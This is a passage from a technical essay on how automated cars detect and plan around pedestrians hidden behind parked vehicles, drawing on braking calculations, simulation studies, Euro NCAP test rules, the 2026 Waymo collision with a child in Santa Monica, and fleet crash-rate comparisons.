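The car can also prepare to brake without slowing down, by pre-filling the brakes. This raises the pressure in the brake lines just enough to bring the pads into contact with the discs. *Experimental Investigation and Performance Evaluation of Automated Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems* describes braking experiments in which pre-filling cut the brakes' response time by up to 36%. If the response normally takes 0.3 seconds, pre-filling could save about 0.1 seconds, or 1.5 metres at 50 km/h. In the dry-road example, that would halve the impact speed. A false alarm would do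 almost no harm, so even a weak radar return could justify pre-filling.

### Driving as if someone might step out

All these responses depend on detecting the hidden person. A planner can instead assume that someone may be there and choose a speed at which the car could still avoid them.

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, turn this into a rule. The car may follow a planned path only if, at the end of each step, it would still have a safe way to stop, whatever emerges from the hidden area. The rule covers only hidden road users who obey traffic rules and stay within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. For a stationary object just beyond the visible stretch of road, it amounts to

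vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

where d is now the distance the car can see and t is the delay before it brakes. With a view of 15 metres, braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, as in their simulation, the limit is about 41 km/h.

They simulated a car approaching a crest at 50 km/h, with a target speed of 54 km/h, and compared three planners:

- A planner that ignored hidden areas kept close to its target speed and could not stop for a stationary vehicle behind the crest.
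- Adding a safety filter stopped the car just in time, but the filter triggered emergency braking whether or not a vehicle was there. When the road was clear, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again.
- The planner that followed the rule from the start slowed down early and stopped for the vehicle without the filter having to intervene.

The simulation assumed that the car perfectly detects everything in its line of sight, and the hidden object was a vehicle, not a pedestrian. It still shows that a car can allow for hidden objects without the needless emergency braking that a last-moment check can cause.

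Someone stepping out from the side makes the problem harder. The car is safe if it can stop in time, or if it will have passed before the pedestrian reaches its path. Suppose the pedestrian needs T seconds to get from the edge of the hidden area to the car's path. At any distance where the car would not get past first, it has to be able to stop, so vt + v²/(2a) must be no more than vT. This gives

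v ≤ 2a(T − t)

For the pedestrian from the German crash data, T is 0.77 seconds. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay, the limit is 16 km/h. Detecting the pedestrian 0.26 seconds sooner would raise it to 31 km/h. Better detection could therefore let a cautious car drive faster if the gain were reliable. But Palffy and colleagues' system gained no time in about a third of their recordings, so a planner that must be safe in the worst case could not rely on it.

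The formula also shows why planners cannot guard against everything. If a child runs out at 3 m/s, T falls to half a second and the speed limit falls to zero, so a car that assumed a running child behind every parked van could not drive down the street. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore accepts a chosen level of risk. Its planner calculates two speed limits from two risk thresholds, one for the car's intended path and one for a fallback path.

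The same work notes that expert drivers usually respond to hidden areas by changing speed rather than path. Where there is room, though, moving over can help more. With 3 metres between the van and the car's path instead of 1.5, the limit in the example rises from 16 to 60 km/h. (The formula does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the side of the car.)

*OcclusionCBF* (2026) tested a safety filter that works with any planner and can steer a robot away from hidden areas. A small wheeled robot approached a blind crossing while a wall hid a second robot. When the first robot ignored the hidden area and responded only after detection, the two collided. With the filter, it steered away before detecting the other robot and reached its goal. A single staged scenario with two small robots is very different from street driving, but the test did use physical hardware and a moving hidden obstacle.

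Driving more slowly all the time adds more travel time than slowing down for radar alarms. Over 100 metres of parked cars, driving at 40 instead of 50 km/h adds 1.8 seconds, while false radar alarms at the rate assumed above would add less than 0.04 seconds. But the lower speed also protects a child who stands still behind a van and then runs out. The radar may not detect that child until the child moves.

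### Getting the view from another vehicle

A vehicle on the other side of the obstruction may have a clear view of the hidden person and could send that information by radio. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *V2V-based Collision-avoidance Decision Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles Interacting with Fully Occluded Pedestrians*, simulated this on a four-lane road. A car in the outer lane hid a crossing pedestrian from an automated car approaching in the next lane. The outer car detected the pedestrian and broadcast their position and velocity. The automated car calculated the time to collision, τ, and if this was 10 seconds or less, it applied a share of its maximum brake pressure equal to

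(10 − τ) / 10

At six seconds, for example, it would brake at 40% of maximum pressure.

At 13 speeds from 16 to 113 km/h, the car with the radio link never hit the pedestrian. Without the link, it avoided a collision only at 16 km/h. The average time to collision at first detection was 8.64 seconds with the link and 0.07 seconds without it. At 72 km/h, the link gave almost six seconds of lead time, far more than radar gave in any of the radar experiments.

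However, the design of the comparison favours the radio link. Zou and colleagues timed the pedestrian so that the automated car would hit them unless it changed speed, and they tested only cases in which a collision was avoidable. All the sensors worked, and a car equipped with the link always had a view of the pedestrian. The car without the link did not slow down as it passed the vehicle blocking its view, although a cautious planner would have. Zou and colleagues also write that fusing sensors cannot reveal fully occluded pedestrians, but the experiments with reflected radar signals contradict this.

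In real traffic, the vehicle with the clear view may have no transmitter. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used recorded movements at intersections in four Chinese cities to estimate how much risk remains when only some vehicles share data. Their risk score adds up the danger over the time that one road user is hidden from another, with more weight for close, fast-moving pairs. The table shows how much of the risk between vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists remained as more vehicles shared data, averaged over the 10% of cases with the highest risk.

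| Vehicles equipped | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changchun | 92% | 81% | 63% | 42% | 0% |
| Tianjin | 91% | 75% | 46% | 20% | 0% |
| Xi'an | 89% | 78% | 52% | 38% | 0% |
| Chongqing | 88% | 78% | 51% | 29% | 0% |
| Simple estimate, 1 − p² | 94% | 75% | 44% | 19% | 0% |

The last row gives a rough explanation of the pattern. The vehicle that sees the hidden person and the vehicle approaching that person both need the equipment. If a share p of vehicles has it, the chance that both do is p², so equipping half of all vehicles covers only a quarter of the pairs.

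Letting ordinary cars receive warnings without sending any would remove much of this problem. In three high-risk scenarios, Wang and colleagues found that receive-only access reduced risk more with 25% of vehicles transmitting than two-way sharing did with 75% transmitting. But they set the risk to zero as soon as the information arrives. Their score leaves out message delays, detection errors and drivers who ignore the warning, and it can't be converted directly into crash numbers.

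Roadside sensors don't need another equipped vehicle, but they work only where someone has installed them. Zou and colleagues note that most are at intersections, while 73% of pedestrian crashes in the American data they cite happened between intersections. Pedestrians' phones could also send warnings, but the children most at risk may not carry one.

### Adding 4D radar to shared perception

In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) simulated shared perception with LiDAR and 4D radar. Up to five vehicles within 70 metres of each other shared features from both sensors, and the network used Doppler velocity to emphasise moving objects. The table shows average precision (AP) when the vehicles shared LiDAR features alone and when they also shared radar features.

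| Weather | Light traffic, LiDAR | Light traffic, with radar | Dense traffic, LiDAR | Dense traffic, with radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 69.5 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| Heavy rain | 63.5 | 75.2 | 61.5 | 68.9 |
| Fog | 36.0 | 64.9 | 35.8 | 56.8 |
| Fog and rain | 33.6 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 54.0 |

In dense traffic in clear weather, where vehicles often block each other's views, radar added less than two points. Its large gains came in fog, where the simulation degraded the LiDAR data but not the radar data. The simulation also left out indirect returns, which can produce ghosts but can also reveal a hidden person. Every system in the table shares data between vehicles, so the scores do not measure how much sharing helps. Yazgan and colleagues leave pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

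The LiDAR-radar network needs 58 milliseconds to process data, but late messages reduce its accuracy. The radar-camera version did better with delays of 200 to 600 milliseconds in fog and heavy rain. A late message should matter less if it contains only a pedestrian's position and velocity. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves 0.3 metres in 200 milliseconds, while a car at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres.

Real recordings for testing this are scarce. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes V2X-Radar as the first real-world dataset for shared perception with 4D radar. According to Yazgan and colleagues, the dataset's public release leaves out the shared data and has problems with the Doppler readings.

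If another vehicle has a clear view behind the van and shares data showing that nobody is there, a cautious planner can safely raise its speed limit. The lack of a return on the car's own radar does not justify that, because a child standing still behind the van would also produce no return.

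## Evidence from test tracks and public roads

Braking calculations leave out much of what affects whether a real car stops in time, including how well its software works. Track tests test the whole car with a child dummy, and crash records show what happens in traffic.

### The obstructed-child test

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes a test in which a child dummy moves at 5 km/h from behind two parked vehicles on the near side of the road and across the path of an approaching car. The test covers six car speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and both daylight and darkness. The laboratory times the dummy so that a car that failed to brake would hit it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across the car's front. On a car 1.8 metres wide, the dummy takes 0.65 seconds to get from the first of these points to the last, so the car has that much longer to respond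 in the easiest case than in the hardest.

The protocol describes the child as running, but 5 km/h is a walking pace. An optional check can add 3 km/h, and the car passes it if it scores above the lowest of five bands.

At 60 km/h, a car that stops in time earns full marks for that combination of speed and position. It earns 75% if it hits the dummy at up to 10 km/h, 50% at up to 20 km/h, 25% at up to 30 km/h and nothing above that. These bands are narrow enough that earlier detection can raise the score. A car at 60 km/h travels 4.3 metres in the 0.26 seconds that Palffy and colleagues gained over a camera alone. On a dry track, braking that much earlier could turn an impact at about 30 km/h into a stop.

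The manufacturer predicts the result for every combination, and the laboratory checks five random combinations by day and five at night. The test is worth 2.5 points. Crash avoidance is worth 100 in total, including 60 for frontal collisions, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. A manufacturer therefore has little reason to add a sensor for this test alone.

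A small family car is nearest the child's path, with a small SUV behind it. The front edge of the family car's bonnet must be 65 to 85 centimetres high, which is lower than a child's head. If the dummy passes in front of that bonnet, its head may be visible before the rest of its body clears the car. The test would then combine partial occlusion with late appearance, and would provide little evidence about a child completely hidden behind a tall van.

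The rules for the test site also limit what radar can contribute. The surroundings must not include highly reflective surfaces, and other objects that could disturb the sensors must be at least 5 metres from the car's path. This excludes house walls that might reveal the hidden dummy by reflection, although radar could still receive returns from underneath the parked vehicles. Every run includes a child dummy, so the score does not show how often a car brakes for parked vehicles with nobody behind them.

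There is still no test in which a pedestrian emerges from behind vehicles on the far side of the road, a gap that Petersson and colleagues pointed out. Euro NCAP's obstructed tests with crossing cars and motorcycles do use both sides.

The score depends on the car's speed at impact, regardless of which sensors it has. Euro NCAP has tested some cars with both LiDAR and radar, such as the NIO ET7, which earned five stars in 2022 under an earlier protocol. But a rating for the whole car does not show what the LiDAR contributed, or even whether the emergency braking used it. There seems to be no public comparison of obstructed-child results by sensor set. Taylor's test of ten production cars came closest, but none of those cars had LiDAR.

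The United States has a similar test in its emergency-braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2024. A child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles while the car approaches at up to 50 km/h, and the car must avoid any contact. The rule sets the required performance but lets manufacturers choose the sensors. As issued, it gave them until September 2029 to comply, and an industry association challenged it in court in January 2025.

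### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the most detailed account and draws on video from a school security camera and from the car.

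The car, a Jaguar I-Pace with nobody inside, had just dropped off a passenger by the school and turned left into another street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, went round to its front and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching car. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from the left, so she was most of the way across its path.

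NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the file that opened investigation PE26001, describes the SUV as double-parked. According to the NTSB's later account, it was in a queue for a stop sign. Either way, the girl came from behind a vehicle on the far side of the road, the case Euro NCAP does not test.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its technology "immediately detected the individual as soon as they began to emerge", and that the car braked hard and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report that Waymo had to file, lists a speed of 6 mph.

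Waymo's fifth-generation cars carry cameras, LiDAR and radar, so this one had the combination recommended in the safety argument. But no published account states which sensor detected the girl first, or whether the radar received any signal from her while she was hidden. An indirect return was physically possible, since she was moving, radar waves can travel beneath a tall SUV, and the other vehicles in the queue could have acted as reflectors. If the radar received such a return, the software may have filtered it out or classified it as too weak to act on.

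The car came very close to stopping in time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance than stopping from 15 mph (17² − 6² = 253, compared with 15² = 225). A car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl. At 17 mph, the car would have stopped in time if it had started braking a tenth of a second sooner, assuming a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². The 0.12-second lead that Palffy and colleagues measured behind vans would have been enough, although that was a lead over a camera and this car also had LiDAR.

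### Was the car going too fast?

The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, only about 40 feet (12 metres) after the car had left a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the collision. That is possible, but the published figures do not establish it. The car had recently turned out of a side street and may still have been accelerating. If it left the school zone at 15 mph, it needed only a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s² to reach 17 mph before it braked.

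NHTSA is investigating whether the car kept to the speed limit and whether it showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools and how the company responded after the impact. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports the police's preliminary finding that the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard.

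Waymo defends the car's performance by citing a model in which a fully attentive human driver in the same situation hits the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If the modelled driver and the car braked equally hard, at between 5 and 8 m/s², the driver must have started braking roughly 0.3 to 0.4 seconds later than the car. The comparison therefore measures how fast the car reacted once the girl was visible. A camera with fast software might have reacted as quickly, so the comparison is not evidence for LiDAR or radar in particular.

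Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model ignores whether the driver should have been more careful before the child came into view. He thinks the right comparison is a careful and competent driver who has noticed the school drop-off and slowed down for it. He also told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release its video, which could show what the child was doing before she emerged.

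However, Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools, while many human drivers exceed it. He says the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed.

Koopman's objection is stronger here, because such a small reduction in speed would have prevented the impact. The car was 8 mph below the limit, but the public record does not show whether it had slowed for the children or was still speeding up after its turn.

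The NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March 2026 and had not determined the probable cause by September. NHTSA opened PE26001 as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and estimated that it covered 3,067 vehicles. The opening file contains no findings. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate recall query into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

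### Crash rates for Waymo's fleet

Waymo publishes comparisons between its driverless cars' crashes and estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Its latest figures, covering more than 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) up to the end of June 2026, show 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. Quartz (2026) reports a 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over 220 million miles up to March 2026.

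A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, led by Waymo researchers, analysed 56.7 million miles of driving. Waymo reports that injury crashes were 92% less frequent for pedestrians and 82% less frequent for cyclists.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, independently compared Waymo crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. The preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts involving their automated cars, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, and kept 64 Waymo crashes.

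| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Driving into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Hitting or being hit by a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |
| Contact with a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |

The overall result is strong, but the pedestrian result is inconclusive. Waymo had one pedestrian crash, compared with about four expected at the human rate, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

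Waymo's own pedestrian figures are based on many more crashes, but also on a very different benchmark. In December 2025, Waymo's website reported a 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, or 87 fewer. This implies that human drivers would have had about 94 and that Waymo had about seven. By the end of that month, its cars had covered 170.7 million driverless miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The benchmark rate for human drivers is therefore at least 0.55 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.08 from police reports, less than a sixth of that.

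Two differences in method justify some of this gap. Waymo's benchmark covers the areas where its cars operate, including central San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas. Kusano and colleagues also add an estimate of the crashes that nobody reported to the police. Seven crashes would be a much less impressive result compared with the lower rate, but some of those seven may have been too minor to appear in police records. Waymo's cars probably do hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers would, but the 93% figure depends heavily on assumptions about how often human drivers hit people.

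Insurance claims avoid some of these reporting problems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human-driven cars and 90% less frequent than for the newest cars with modern driver assistance. The small difference suggests that the age of the cars in the benchmark explains little of Waymo's advantage. But these claims data do not separate pedestrians from other injured people.

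### Why crash rates cannot isolate the sensors

Waymo's cars differ from human-driven cars in many ways besides their sensors. They have no human driver who might be drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and they follow detailed maps and keep to speed limits. They also often drive empty, which by itself lowers the injury rate. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside.

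The largest crash reductions are weak evidence about the detection of hidden road users. Waymo's cars drove into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, but the vehicle ahead is normally in plain view. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, of the eleven crash types Kusano and colleagues compared, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Better detection of hidden vehicles might explain part of that reduction, but so might stopping reliably at red lights.

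Results also vary between cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Waymo uses the same kinds of sensor in both cities, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as the streets, the traffic or how often people report crashes.

Other companies have had much worse results with similar equipment. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 carried LiDAR and radar. It detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly predicted that she would cross its path. Cruise's driverless taxis also had cameras, LiDAR and radar. Regulators stopped them in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. These cases show that having the sensors is not enough to make a car safe, but they don't show how the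 same cars would have performed without one of the sensors.

The open-source system Autoware is a more extreme example. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one version in simulation and on a track in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. That version had about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for. Differences in software can evidently affect safety far more than adding a radar plausibly could.

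Teoh and colleagues could not compare Waymo with Tesla's camera-only fleet, because Waymo was the only company whose published mileage they could use and their data end in 2024, before Tesla started its robotaxi service. Axios reports that the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and offered a 50% discount for driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. A human driver normally supervises that software, so the discount is not evidence of how well cameras work by themselves. Even with good figures for both companies, a comparison would also reflect differences in their software, maps, routes and speeds.

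The ideal experiment would run two fleets on the same streets, identical except that only one has radar. If radar prevented one in five pedestrian injury crashes, researchers would need about 280 such crashes in the fleet with radar and 350 in the other to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Waymo's cars had about seven in well over 100 million miles, so each fleet would have to drive several billion miles, more than ten times the distance Waymo's cars have covered so far. An effect limited to hidden pedestrians would be even harder to detect.

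### Replaying real conflicts without one sensor

Replaying recorded conflicts would be much quicker. An operator could collect every case in which a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstacle, then run the perception software on the original sensor data with and without the radar. The recording remains valid until one version would have braked when the recorded car did not. After that, the operator would need a simulator to calculate the speed at impact.

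Engineers would need to retrain the software without radar rather than just switch the radar off. The recordings would have to keep the radar's weakest signals. They would also have to include drives past parked vehicles with nobody behind them, which the recordings of Palffy and colleagues lack, so that engineers could compare the versions with and without radar at the same false alarm rate.

No operator seems to have published such a study. Waymo has the recordings to attempt one. The Santa Monica collision would be a good first case, because braking a tenth of a second sooner would have prevented it. If the car stored enough of its radar data, a replay could show whether the girl's movement was detectable before she stepped out from behind the Suburban.
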